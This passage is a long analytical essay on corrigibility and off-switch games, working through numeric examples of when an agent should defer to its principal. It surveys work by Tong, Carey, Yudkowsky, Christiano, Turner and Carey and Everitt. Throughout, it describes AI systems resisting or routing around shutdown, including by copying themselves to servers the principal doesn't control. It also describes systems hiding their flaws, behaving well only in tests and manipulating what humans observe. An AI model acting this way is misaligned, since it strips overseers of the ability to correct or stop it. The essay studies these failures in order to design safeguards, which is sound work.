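If the agent can't send messages, it should always defer. The human then approves only on B4, for an average of 7.5. If it has two messages, it should use them to tell A1 from A2 and act without deferring on A3, for an average of 9.875. With three messages, it can report everything and always defer, for an average of 10.375. A1 and A2 can be arbitrarily rare if the stakes in those cases are high enough to keep the entries the same. Giving the agent two messages instead of none can therefore take it from always deferring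 to hardly ever deferring.

But how often an agent skips the question doesn't reliably indicate how much the principal would lose by requiring it to ask. With two messages, an agent that always had to defer could use one message for both A1 and A3 and would average 9.75. Requiring deference would lose the principal only 0.125 here, compared with 0.75 in the first file deletion.

### Whether the principal treats a question as news

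When an agent asks only in some situations, a human who knows its rule can learn something from being asked. In the first file deletion, the human can infer that the code is modern. The human would have made the same two decisions without that inference, so the example also holds for people who infer nothing from being asked. In other cases the inference matters a lot.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor can't see. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they expect the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it proceed.

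An operator who treats the robot's questions as routine would approve the grab even if the robot asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that foresees the approval goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and they stop the grab. Without that understanding, the operator would stop the grab only if they already thought a hazard was more than about 34% likely.

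The robot assigns a probability of one half to the operator minding a hazard. Tong calculates that, at this probability, asking questions that the operator takes seriously is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more per proposal than never asking. The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. If it could also drop the plan, as in the original off-switch game, it could sometimes avoid the accident without the operator's help.

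Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn that the shelf is unsafe. With a bad bracket, nine grabs in ten topple the stack or drop the item. This never happens with a sound bracket, so one such accident is enough to show that the bracket is bad. The robot can also ask in advance, even though the operator will ignore the first question, because the operator will remember it in the next round. Tong proves that this is better than never asking if the robot thinks the operator is likely enough to mind. In the example, the threshold is a little over 12% if later rounds count for almost as much as the present one. Neither kind of learning helps if the first accident is the one the switch was meant to prevent.

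Tong suggests asking questions rarely so that they stay informative. An agent that always defers can't do this. It asks the same question whatever it has found, so it has to use its report to tell the principal what it has found.

A principal who ignores what a question implies can even be worse off with more information. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, giving such a human more information lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so an agent that cared only about the payoff would have a reason to keep the human less informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human plays optimally. They also find that giving the human a way to state preferences removes one of the incentives to interfere.

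### Why object to a bypass that helps the principal?

In these games, an agent that skips the question does so because that gives the human the highest payoff. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about this behavior still. First, it is useful to understand when agents avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. Second, the payoffs may not capture everything the human wants. Most payoff functions are too simple to express complicated preferences, so an agent that maximizes one may serve the human's full preferences less well. Garber and colleagues conclude that designers should weigh payoff against deference for each use.

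The first answer is a reason to study the behaviour but not to object to it. The second is an objection only if the payoffs omit something people lose when an agent bypasses them. In the file deletion example, the agent bypasses the human half the time and raises the average payoff by 0.75, so the loss would have to be more than 1.5 per bypass for always deferring to be better. Some principals may value being asked that much, but they would be valuing control itself, which is not part of the agent's usefulness.

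The omitted effect could also be a harm. Suppose legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the backups too, so that running it is worth −x instead of −1. If neither party knows this, always deferring gives no protection, because a human with version 2.0 approves the code anyway. If the human knows and the agent doesn't, a human who is always asked will stop everything on version 2.0 once x is above 5, which makes always deferring worth 0. An agent that runs legacy code without asking averages (8 − x)/4, because a human who knows the agent's rule still approves modern code on version 2.0. Always deferring is therefore better only if x is above 8. An omitted harm favours deference only if the principal knows about it and it outweighs the good actions they would stop because they lack the agent's information.

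A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on omitted payoffs, is that in the game, as in the original, acting without asking and disabling the switch are a single move. If legacy code instead took a minute to have any effect, the agent could start it without asking but leave the switch working. A human who knew the agent's rule could then infer that the code is legacy, stop it on version 2.0 and let it run on version 1.0. The average would be 2, the same as with a full report. So the example may justify starting without asking, but not disabling the switch.

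This depends on the human drawing the right inference. Otherwise, they will stop legacy code on version 1.0 and let it run on version 2.0, and the average falls back to 1. An agent that expected this would again have a reason to disable the switch. The same is true if the action takes effect too quickly for the human to stop it.

An agent may also be wrong about how much more it knows than its principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a model that finds evidence of massive fraud by the business it is working for. The model seems to have knowledge that nobody else would act on, but the evidence may have an innocent explanation, someone may already be investigating, or somebody may have planted it to provoke the model. The model may have no way to check. Anthropic therefore wants it to prefer raising concerns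 or declining to continue over more drastic action on its own.

In the file deletion example, the agent knows exactly which facts it is missing and how likely each possibility is. The model in the fraud case may not know there is an innocent explanation to look for. If it wrongly assumes it knows everything its principal knows, it will conclude that it never needs to defer, and the result about the better-informed party will seem to support that conclusion.

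### What a report has to achieve

If an agent knows far more than its principal and defers without explaining, the principal has to decide on the basis of averages. However careful they are, they will stop good actions and approve bad ones. The agent can prevent this with a report that distinguishes the situations in which the principal would decide differently. The report doesn't have to convey everything the agent knows, and in both file deletions one word is enough.

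Choosing what to report is harder if the agent doesn't know what the principal cares about. Tong describes a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent discovers that rewriting the login system would expose a latent timing bug. A description of the bug itself may mean little to the executive, but if the agent reports that some customers would be unable to log in at busy times, the executive can weigh that against the benefits of the rewrite. An agent that didn't know whether the executive cared more about reliability or speed would have to report the effects on both.

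The principal must also understand the report correctly. Suppose the agent in the first file deletion always knows which code it has, but the human takes the report to mean the opposite with probability r, and allows for this when deciding. For small r, always deferring is worth

$$\frac{3(1-r)-5r+5(1-r)-r}{4}=2-3.5r$$

This is higher than 7/4 only if r is below 1/14, or about 7%. Reports with an error rate r between 1/14 and 3/8 still help, but the principal would be better off if the agent ran legacy code without asking.

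If the human never misunderstands but each decision takes time worth c, always deferring yields 2 − c. Asking only about modern code yields 7/4 − c/2, because the agent asks half as often. Always deferring is therefore better only if c is below 0.5.

The agent's reports also have to be honest. In these games the agent shares the human's payoffs, so it has no selfish reason to lie, but a real agent might have one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that ranks deference first, then preserving access to the switch, then truthfulness, and the task last, so that no gain on the task can justify lying or bypassing the switch. The paper proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. This ranking makes the agent defer whatever the payoffs are, but it doesn't make deference worthwhile. In the first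 file deletion example, an agent that always defers and has no way to report averages a payoff of only 1.

A principal who can't check a report has to decide how far to trust it. Anthropic argues that relying on an AI for information can be healthy, as relying on a good doctor can be, if people's trust responds to how reliable the source is. For an agent's reports, that means checking a sample against what later turned out to be true, including reports on actions the principal stopped. Anthropic expects to give its models more freedom to act on their own judgement as tools for sharing context, verifying claims and communicating improve. These tools would also make an agent's deference more useful, because a principal who can get the relevant facts from the agent and check them loses less by keeping the decision.

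## Allowing for errors in the agent's model of the principal

Having an agent ask for the facts it knows it is missing, and having the principal check its reports, does little good if the agent is wrong about how to work out what its principal wants. This error is called misspecification if the agent cannot correct it by learning within its model. A misspecified agent can ignore an instruction to stop that it should obey, even if it is honest, devoted to its principal and attentive to evidence.

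Suppose the file-deleting agent starts with the correct estimate that a folder is junk with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Its designers also gave it a rule that each month a folder stays unopened doubles the odds that it is junk. After five months the odds are 128 to 1, and the agent is about 99% sure. But this principal keeps contracts and tax records for years without opening them, so five unopened months are no evidence that a folder is junk, and the right probability is still 0.8.

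Now the principal, who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, tells the agent not to delete the folder. The agent believes good deletions are so common that most stops are mistakes, so even after the stop it estimates an 84% chance that the folder is junk and values ignoring the stop at 5.2 on average. By the correct probabilities, there is an 83% chance that the principal needs a file in the folder, and ignoring the stop is worth −14.8. Because of the doubling rule, the agent takes a bad deletion for a good one and the stop for a mistake. An agent that maximises its own estimate of the principal's interests may therefore ignore a stop in the very cases where that estimate is wrong.

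### A game with a sign error

Carey (2017, revised 2018) uses a small game to show how much such an error can matter. As in Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives orders and the machine decides whether to follow them. The machine chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, which is worth 2 on good days and −50 on bad days. Good and bad days are equally common, and only the human knows which kind of day it is.

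The risky action's value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 on a good day and 1 on a bad day. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. With this error, the machine values the risky action at 2 on a good day and 54 on a bad day. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. It is uncertain about θ and assigns the correct probabilities, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

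The sign error and a bad day coincide 5% of the time. The result is then −50, which takes 2.5 off the average. No other case pays more than 2, so the human can't bring the average above zero. If the human always orders the better action, the average is

$$0.9\times\frac{2+1}{2}+0.1\times\frac{2-50}{2}=-1.05$$

By the same arithmetic, the human would do better without the machine unless the chance of the error was below about 6%.

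Adding an off switch makes no difference if the machine decides whether to obey it. Suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started the risky action. The faulty machine values carrying on at 2 or 54, so it ignores the order. It also assumes that the human chooses the best action more than 99% of the time. By its scoring, stopping the risky action is a mistake on any kind of day, so it treats the order as one of the human's rare slips and learns nothing from it about what kind of day it is. If it discovered by some other means that the day was a bad one, it would expect carrying on to be worth even more.

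Thorstad thinks an agent that resisted an emphatic request to stop would have to be "badly confused" about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. The faulty machine is badly confused because of one wrong character in its code, even though its designers gave it the right aim and the right kind of uncertainty.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey every shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working machine takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty machine starts on the risky action, but the human stops it and the result is 0, so the average is 0.9. A human who also lets the machine take the risky action on good days can average 1.45. That is 2.5 more than the same human gets without the hard-coded stop, so the stop recovers the whole expected loss.

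### Routes around the button

Hard-coding stops working if the machine can reach the risky outcome by a path on which no shutdown order is possible. Because humans occasionally order a shutdown by mistake and the faulty machine would obey, it estimates that this path is slightly better and takes it. The result on bad days is again −50, and the expected loss is again 2.5. A real agent might do the equivalent by copying itself, before starting work, to a server that its principal doesn't control.

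Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, working machines shut down as well as faulty ones, and the human, who gains nothing from the reward, averages 0. The reward could instead match what the machine would expect to get by continuing from the point where the button can stop it. Small differences would then determine its behaviour. It leaves the button alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if it can reuse the parts for something else. A machine kept exactly indifferent would have no basis for choosing, and if it broke every tie by deferring, it would defer at every point where it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

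A test of the machine's model can miss an error because of that same error. Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard in which a robot obeys its early orders and checks that its model would have predicted them. Carey imagines a system that can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both as the same action. The human keeps ordering the better action, and the system passes the check because it predicts every order. It then performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the system ignores shutdown orders from then on.

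A shutdown button is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed. Carey therefore argues that it should not depend on a flawless prior, reward function and list of actions, and would prefer to implement it in a small module whose code people can verify. An override alone is not enough, because the rest of the system could remove the module or work around it, so the system also needs a reason not to do so, however wrong its model is. Carey thinks a system with both is feasible.

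### When there is nothing left to learn

Carey's machine has a bug, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a coauthor of Soares and colleagues' paper, makes a related argument about agents that learn as their designers intended. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, begins with the case in which uncertainty does make an AI accept shutdown.

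The AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct, and that people know which one and act accordingly. It leans towards the first and starts pursuing it, but then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose it could achieve 100 by pursuing the correct function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one. People are less capable and would achieve only 60, but they would be pursuing the right thing. The AI's options might then look like this:

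| What the AI does | Average value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing the first function | 0 |
| Picks one of the other two at random | 50 |
| Finds the best compromise between those two | 55 |
| Shuts down and leaves the work to people | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which function is correct, then pursues it | 100 |

The AI stays on only because the last option is available. Without it, the AI would shut down, even though it is much more capable than the people it would leave in charge. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it gains nothing more by deferring to them. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

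As Arbital explains, making the AI believe that it can never find out which function is correct would not keep it deferential. The AI had a reason to shut down only because people's behaviour would fit the correct function, and if it does, the AI can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the function, the AI has no reason to leave things to them. An AI that regards its doubt as permanent would just act on the average of the possible functions, as in the off-switch game.

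The argument is alarming only if the AI ends up with the wrong objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between Yudkowsky and Russell, gives an absurd example. People have tried to build an AI that serves their preferences, but it has learned to care only about their favourite colour, and it plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to listen to people. Once it asks and someone says "red", it has no uncertainty left and goes ahead with red paperclips, because it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

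### Would an agent with a correct model need a switch?

If the agent has learned its principal's interests correctly, it has no reason to resist except when the principal is mistaken. Suppose the file-deleting agent has read its principal's notes and knows which folders are junk. It deletes only those, which is worth 8 on average to the principal. If a principal who is wrong 5% of the time can veto each deletion, the average falls to 7.6. The switch then reduces the average by 0.4, because the agent makes no bad proposals to block.

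In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky agrees that a rule that learned human preferences perfectly would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge. But such an AI wouldn't accept correction, and if its builders had left out one line of the code, the resulting AI would not let them add it.

A principal also can't tell from an agent's confidence which kind of agent they have. An agent that has read the notes correctly and an agent that relies on the unopened-folder rule can both be 99% sure that a folder is junk, and both will regard being stopped as a mistake. Some agents would rarely need stopping, but a principal needs independent evidence that their agent is one of them before removing the switch for that reason.

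### Whether a broad prior keeps doubt alive

Russell objects that the paperclip AI gives zero probability to everything except a few colours of paperclip, which no sensible designer would allow. He proposes starting from a weak prior, which spreads probability over a great many possible preferences, and narrowing it gradually. In the meantime the AI acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. Yudkowsky replies that an AI will stop asking while still uncertain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further information than it would gain, and will then act on the average of the preferences it still considers possible.

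Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and can't be corrected. A broad prior makes this less likely, because it keeps the truth among the possibilities the AI considers. But it doesn't ensure the AI interprets evidence correctly.

The unopened folders show the difference. The agent never ruled out that the principal needed a file. Under the doubling rule, it reached odds of 128 to 1 in favor of junk after five months. This would have taken seven months if it had started at even odds, and nine if it had started at 4 to 1 against junk. Starting with more doubt would have delayed the mistake but not prevented it.

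The agent would also need to doubt the doubling rule. A designer could include other rules in the prior, such as one for people who never open their records, and the agent could then learn which rule fits its principal. This works for errors that the designer anticipates. The designer could instead include every possible rule, but Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will rely on approximations, which can also contain errors. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* calls it "categorically impossible" to eliminate errors in models of people without fully simulating their minds.

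That discussion also distinguishes correcting an agent's beliefs from correcting the rule it uses to form them. An agent that is uncertain about its principal's preferences lets the principal correct its beliefs about them, but might not let the principal correct the rule. If the principal tried to replace the doubling rule, the agent would use that rule to predict that the new version would leave a lot of junk undeleted. It would therefore have a reason to resist the repair, just as Soares and colleagues' agent has a reason to resist a new utility function.

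Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. Suppose the AI's prior excludes people's exact preferences but includes a close approximation. If acting on that approximation gives people 99.9% of the value, they are still far better off than without the AI. Russell is right, and his argument counts against Astral Codex Ten's remark that the same considerations apply to an AI whose utility function is 0.1% off, because an agent that delivers 99.9% of the possible value does little harm by refusing to stop.

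But Russell measures the error by its results, whereas a designer can directly control only the specification. Carey's sign error is a tiny mistake in the specification, but it turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54. Yudkowsky expects any rule people now know how to write down to lead an AI far from human values, even after it has learned all it can. That claim is much stronger than Carey's game can support, because Carey simply assumes the game's 10% chance of error.

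### Staying on as an action that needs permission

Russell has another reply, which applies even to the AI that wants to stay on and learn. To "do nothing, keep observing" is an action, and people may have reasons to object to it. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If it isn't sure that observing is harmless, then by the original off-switch theorem it should announce its plan and let people switch it off. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell questions whether there is any problem with the AI staying on.

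This works for an AI that thinks staying on might be a mistake. The AI in the table estimates that staying on will yield 100 instead of 60, whichever of the two functions is correct, so nothing people could tell it about those functions would make shutting down the better choice. Like the robot that is certain of U, it has no positive reason to keep its off switch. Even if the observing is harmless, the AI's later actions may cause harm.

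A designer might therefore try to make the AI doubt its own learning. Arbital describes an AI that takes people's attempts to shut it down as a sign that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer however much evidence it considers. But the AI can treat this sign as more evidence, adjust its estimate and trust the result. Arbital compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent that situation, but nobody had yet turned one into a design for an AI that accepts shutdown.

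Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose a more practical form of self-doubt. An AI could remain unsure whether it is a misspecified version of itself, or whether it is still in a test. If it expects that refusing to stop in a test would prevent its release, it has a reason to comply, because it can pursue its objective in the real world only if it is released. They warn that an AI able to reason this way might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them. An AI confident that it was no longer in a test would lose this reason to comply, just as the paperclip AI loses its reason to listen once it knows the colour.

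They also suggest studying deference that doesn't rely on doubt. A doctor may be sure that a patient should have an anaesthetic, and may expect the patient to refuse, but still has to ask and accept the answer.

### The agent's estimate and the principal's

The agent with the doubling rule is 99% sure of a deletion when it should be 80% sure. With a principal who is wrong 5% of the time, the agent and a well-informed judge would value the options as follows:

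| | Agent's estimate | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 9.7 | 4 |
| Defer to the principal | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Value of deference (Δ) | −0.3 | 3.4 |

An enforced stop would prevent the agent from bypassing the switch, as it otherwise does. But the stop would also apply when the agent's 99% confidence is justified, leaving the principal about 0.3 worse off per deletion. The agent can't distinguish justified from unjustified confidence, so the principal has to weigh the two cases by how common they are.

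Let q be the share of the agent's 99% judgements for which the correct probability is only 80%. Compared with letting the agent bypass the switch, an enforced stop gains

$$3.4\,q-0.305\,(1-q)$$

on average, which is positive if q is more than 0.305/3.705, or about 8%. The principal doesn't need to think the agent is usually wrong. If slightly more than one in twelve of its confident judgements is mistaken in this way, the enforced stop is better overall.

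An audit can estimate this without anyone knowing the correct probability for each folder. At the break-even point, 97.4% of the deletions that the agent is 99% sure about are good, so about 26 in every 1,000 are bad, while the agent would predict 10. A review of 1,000 folders would usually reveal that difference, but a review of 50 would not, because the expected number of bad deletions would be about one in either case.

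The threshold depends on how reliable the principal is and on how much each decision costs them:

| Principal's error rate | Break-even q if decisions cost nothing | Break-even q if each decision costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost 0% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 22% | 36% |

An enforced stop takes stronger evidence against the agent to justify when the principal is careless or busy, and weaker evidence when bad actions cause larger losses. If deleting a needed file had a value of −200 instead of −20, and the principal were wrong 5% of the time, an enforced stop would be better even if all of the agent's confident judgements were well founded.

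The 8% threshold also applies to the agent's own choice, since it would defer voluntarily if it saw more than an 8% chance that its confidence was mistaken in this way. But the agent with the doubling rule has no such doubt, and Carey's faulty machine assigns zero probability to having a sign error. That machine expects the risky action to be worth 28 on average, when the true average is −24. The 90% and 10% in Carey's game are the designer's probabilities, and only someone outside the machine can use them to see that it needs a hard-coded stop.

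The same is true of any agent that a principal is considering for use. The agent calculates its usefulness on the assumption that its model is right. Before deployment, the principal should instead average over the models that it might turn out to have:

$$V(\text{design})=\sum_{m}P(m)\,V(\text{design}\mid m)$$

m is a possible model of the principal, P(m) is the probability that the agent holds that model, and V is the expected value judged by the principal's interests. With an enforced stop, V also depends on whether the agent can evade the stop. If the file-deleting agent evaded it half the time, whether or not its confidence was justified, the break-even point would still be 8%, but the stop would do only half as much good.

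Theory is of little use in estimating P(m). Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the rewards of two outcomes produces others that don't. Under this assumption, nearly every agent would resist shutdown if it had enough alternatives.

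Thorstad finds that assumption implausible, giving the example of someone who finds an unattended albino snake. They could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but adding to this list hardly makes them less likely to walk away. They have learned that stealing is wrong, and trained AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases. That is a good reason not to assume that most agents are misspecified, but it doesn't establish that fewer than one in twelve of a particular agent's confident judgements are misspecified.

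A principal with no good estimate of q can still decide what to do first. Suppose either all of the agent's 99% judgements are well founded or all of them should be 80%. Keeping an enforced stop for the first 200 deletions loses about 61 in total if the agent is right and gains 680 if it is wrong. By then the principal will have seen about 2 bad folders if the agent is right and about 40 if it is wrong, which is enough to decide whether to keep the stop.

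## Agents that aim to keep the principal in control

An enforced stop protects a principal from an agent that is wrongly sure of itself, but only if the agent doesn't work around the stop. Carey therefore wanted the agent to have a reason to leave the stop alone, however wrong its model is. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) suggests one in a blog post titled *Corrigibility*, like the paper by Soares and colleagues. People want to stay in control of their assistants, so an assistant that tries to do what they want will help them stay in control.

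### Stopping because the principal wants it

Christiano uses "corrigible" for much more than accepting shutdown. A corrigible AI also helps people find out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed, helps them clarify what they want, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. This is intent corrigibility, because it concerns what the agent is trying to do.

Christiano's agent is "act-based", meaning it considers what its principal wants in the short term. When the principal presses the off button, the agent turns off because the principal wants it to. It doesn't need to treat the press as evidence about anything else or have a carefully balanced reward for shutting down.

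The argument has five premises, and each could fail:

1. The principal wants to be able to correct and stop the agent. A principal who is busy or too trusting may not care about this, and the agent would then have little reason to preserve it.
2. The agent is trying to do what its principal wants in the short term. Training might instead produce an agent that tries to win praise, or one that pursues its own idea of the principal's long-term good.
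3. The agent can tell which actions would take control away from the principal. It may miss a subtle case, such as advice that leaves out an option.
4. The wish for control outweighs whatever else the principal wants at the time. Someone who sends a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee, and would be happier still with a cure for cancer, so the agent might give up some of the principal's control for a large enough benefit.
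5. A roughly corrigible agent helps to remove its remaining flaws faster than new ones appear. It may fail to notice them, or one of the flaws may affect how it reports the others.

If the first four premises hold, the agent preserves its off switch. If the fifth holds too, it becomes more corrigible over time.

The agent can still have this reason to defer after it is no longer uncertain, because one of the things it learns is that the principal wants to be able to stop it.

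If the argument is sound, the principal gets the same results as with an enforced shutdown that the agent can't evade, and nobody has to protect the off switch from the agent.

### Estimating how much the principal wants control

The wish for control is one more fact about the principal that the agent has to estimate. The agent that misread the unopened folders expected to gain 5.2 by ignoring a stop. If it also counts the principal's wish to be obeyed, it will stop only if it values that wish at more than 5.2. If the folder were a hundred times as important, the agent would have to value the wish at more than 520. Whatever fixed value the agent gives the wish, it will expect to gain more by carrying on in some cases, and an agent that overestimates the good it can do will find such cases more often.

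Christiano can reply that the agent should predict the principal's reaction instead of adding up benefits. One version, the approval-directed agent, considers how happy its principal would say they would be with an action. Here the action is deleting a folder after being told not to, and most principals would object, however valuable the agent thinks the deletion is.

Christiano expects such objections to be easy to predict. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of people to know that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button, and it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a misleading plan. Smarter agents should be better at these predictions, and people will see a lot of evidence about the predictions before agents become very capable.

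This solves the problem of large stakes only if the agent predicts what the principal would say now, knowing what they know now. If it predicts how happy they would be afterwards, a cure for cancer would make up for ignoring an order to stop, and the agent would again be relying on its own estimate of the results. So the agent must serve its principal's present wishes here, even though considered interests are the better measure of its usefulness. It will sometimes stop when carrying on would have been better for the principal.

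Christiano agrees that corrigibility is fragile in an agent that shares its principal's long-term values and accepts correction only because it serves those values. A slight difference in values would then make the agent and principal adversaries. He expects the same problem in agents that infer their principal's values through a misspecified model.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that act-based agents escape this problem. Early in training, an agent will probably learn stand-ins for its principal's wishes, such as spoken approval or body language. Refusing to shut down would score badly on some of these stand-ins but might score well enough on others to compensate. Christiano's claim that prediction is easy mostly applies to situations like those in training. For other situations, he relies on adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that make the agent fail and then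 train it on them.

### Whether a flawed agent helps to repair itself

Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an error in those preferences would carry over to the next generation. A corrigible agent would prefer successors that share its principal's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that the principal would want the approximation to improve. Christiano concludes that many slightly flawed agents would develop towards the same good result, and calls this a broad basin of attraction. If so, the builders would not have to get the first version exactly right.

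How much an agent improves depends on how fast it gains and loses flaws. Suppose the first version has 20 flaws, and each update fixes half of the existing flaws but introduces three new ones. The number falls to 13, then to 9.5, and settles at 6. Now suppose that one of the three new flaws in each update is one that the agent doesn't report and nobody else notices. The known flaws would settle at 4, which looks like an improvement, while the hidden ones would increase by one with every update.

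An agent may also have a reason to hide a flaw. Harms gives the example of an agent that cares more about people's happiness than they would want on reflection. If the agent admits this, people will correct it and, by its own standards, be less happy. Its wish to be corrected conflicts with the flaw, and it is unclear which would determine what the agent does.

Christiano grants that some small changes to an agent would take it out of the basin, and says designers must make such changes unlikely. Carey's sign error, a single wrong character, is one such change. Designers therefore can't conclude that an agent is roughly corrigible just because its code is nearly correct.

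Yudkowsky argues against relying on corrigibility unless people can formalize it and check it themselves. An AI that seems corrigible while it is less capable than people might behave very differently when it reconsiders the same principle with greater intelligence. Christiano replies that corrigibility would affect how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle it explicitly considers. He gives about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. He also concedes that learning to be corrigible doesn't protect an agent against failures of learning.

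### Intentions and effects

Intentions are hard to observe, and an agent with good ones can still leave people worse off. In 2020 the researcher Alexander Turner proposed looking at effects instead. An agent is non-obstructive if turning it on leaves people no worse able to get what they want, for a whole range of goals that they might have:

$$V_P(\text{on})\ge V_P(\text{off})\quad\text{for every goal }P\text{ in the range}$$

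V_P(on) is the value that people with goal P can expect if they turn the agent on and then pursue P as well as they can. V_P(off) is what they can expect if they never turn it on.

The example of the family with the garden agent shows how this test differs from corrigibility. Suppose the family can achieve a value of 6 without any agent, whether they want the garden tidy or wild.

| | Family wants it tidy | Family wants it wild |
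|---|---|---|
| No agent | 6 | 6 |
| Always mows and can't be stopped | 10 | 0 |
| Always mows but stops on request | 10 | 6 |
| Does whatever the family wants and can't be stopped | 10 | 10 |

The agent in the second row is obstructive, because a family that wants a wild garden would be better off without the agent. An off switch fixes this, as the third row shows. The last agent is non-obstructive even without a switch. Turner accepts that result, but thinks people would still want to be able to correct an agent, because it is hard to know in advance that an agent is like the last one.

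An off switch also doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. If the agent mows the whole garden within a minute of being turned on, a family that wants it wild gets 0, even though the agent would have stopped on request.

Non-obstruction is stricter than requiring an agent to be useful on average. If there is a 90% chance that the family wants a tidy garden, the unstoppable mower is worth 9 on average, more than the 6 they would get without an agent. Non-obstruction still rules it out because of the 10% chance that they want something else. This is a sensible precaution if nobody can estimate how likely each goal is, but it may reject an agent that would benefit its principal on average.

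Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that Turner's use of "corrigibility" fits the paper by Soares and colleagues but not Christiano's broader use. In the broader sense, an AI is corrigible roughly when it leaves its user in control, and Shah noted that this can be defined by the AI's intent or by its impact. An agent that tries to leave its user in control but fails is corrigible only by intent, while one that leaves its user in control because it is too weak to do otherwise is corrigible only by impact.

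Shah cares about the intent-based version because it might hold in any environment, whereas an agent's effects depend on where people use it. Shah also thinks corrigibility offers more than non-obstruction, because if the agent is slow enough for people to keep correcting it, they can improve it until it actively helps them. Turner thought this might be true under further conditions, possibly including how intelligent the people are.

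### What obedience, vigilance and caution guarantee

*Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives exact conditions for control over shutdown. In its model, the agent acts, the human asks for shutdown or doesn't, and the agent then responds. H = 0 means the human asks for shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent shuts down, along with any other agents it has created. U is the value of the result to the human, and U with the subscript S = 0 is what that value would be if the agent shut down.

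An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience means that the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, even in situations where the human would not normally ask. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" means imposing the request from outside the model.
- Ensuring vigilance means that the agent's behaviour always leaves the human ready to ask for shutdown when it is needed. Shutdown is needed if, given what the human can see, letting the agent proceed would be worse on average than shutting it down.
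- Caution means that shutting the agent down does no harm on average, or E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

Such an agent is always beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least zero. Whenever proceeding would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks and an obedient agent stops. In every other case, proceeding is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as one that always shuts down, and caution ensures that this is worth at least zero:

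$$E[U]\ge E[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$$

A beneficial agent isn't necessarily more useful with its switch than without it, because a human who asks for shutdown too often still counts as vigilant. The file-deleting agent's nervous principal is vigilant in this sense, and deferring to them was worth more than nothing but less than deleting the files at once. The guarantee is only that the agent will be no worse than nothing, while Δ measures whether the switch improves it.

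Constant supervision may be impractical, so *Human Control* defines a second kind of agent. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down whenever proceeding would be worse for the human, whether or not they ask. If it is also cautious, it is beneficial by the same argument. Every shutdown-instructable agent is shutdown aligned, but a shutdown-aligned agent can ignore what the human says.

Sometimes the only way to be shutdown aligned is to keep the human vigilant and do as they ask. This is true of a cautious agent that controls whether it shuts down and doesn't always shut down. Its uncertainty about the human's values must also mean that, whenever the human has asked for shutdown or has not been vigilant, it can't rule out that shutting down would be better. But the theorem shows only that such an agent obeys the requests it actually receives. It might disobey a request that a vigilant human in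 its situation would never make.

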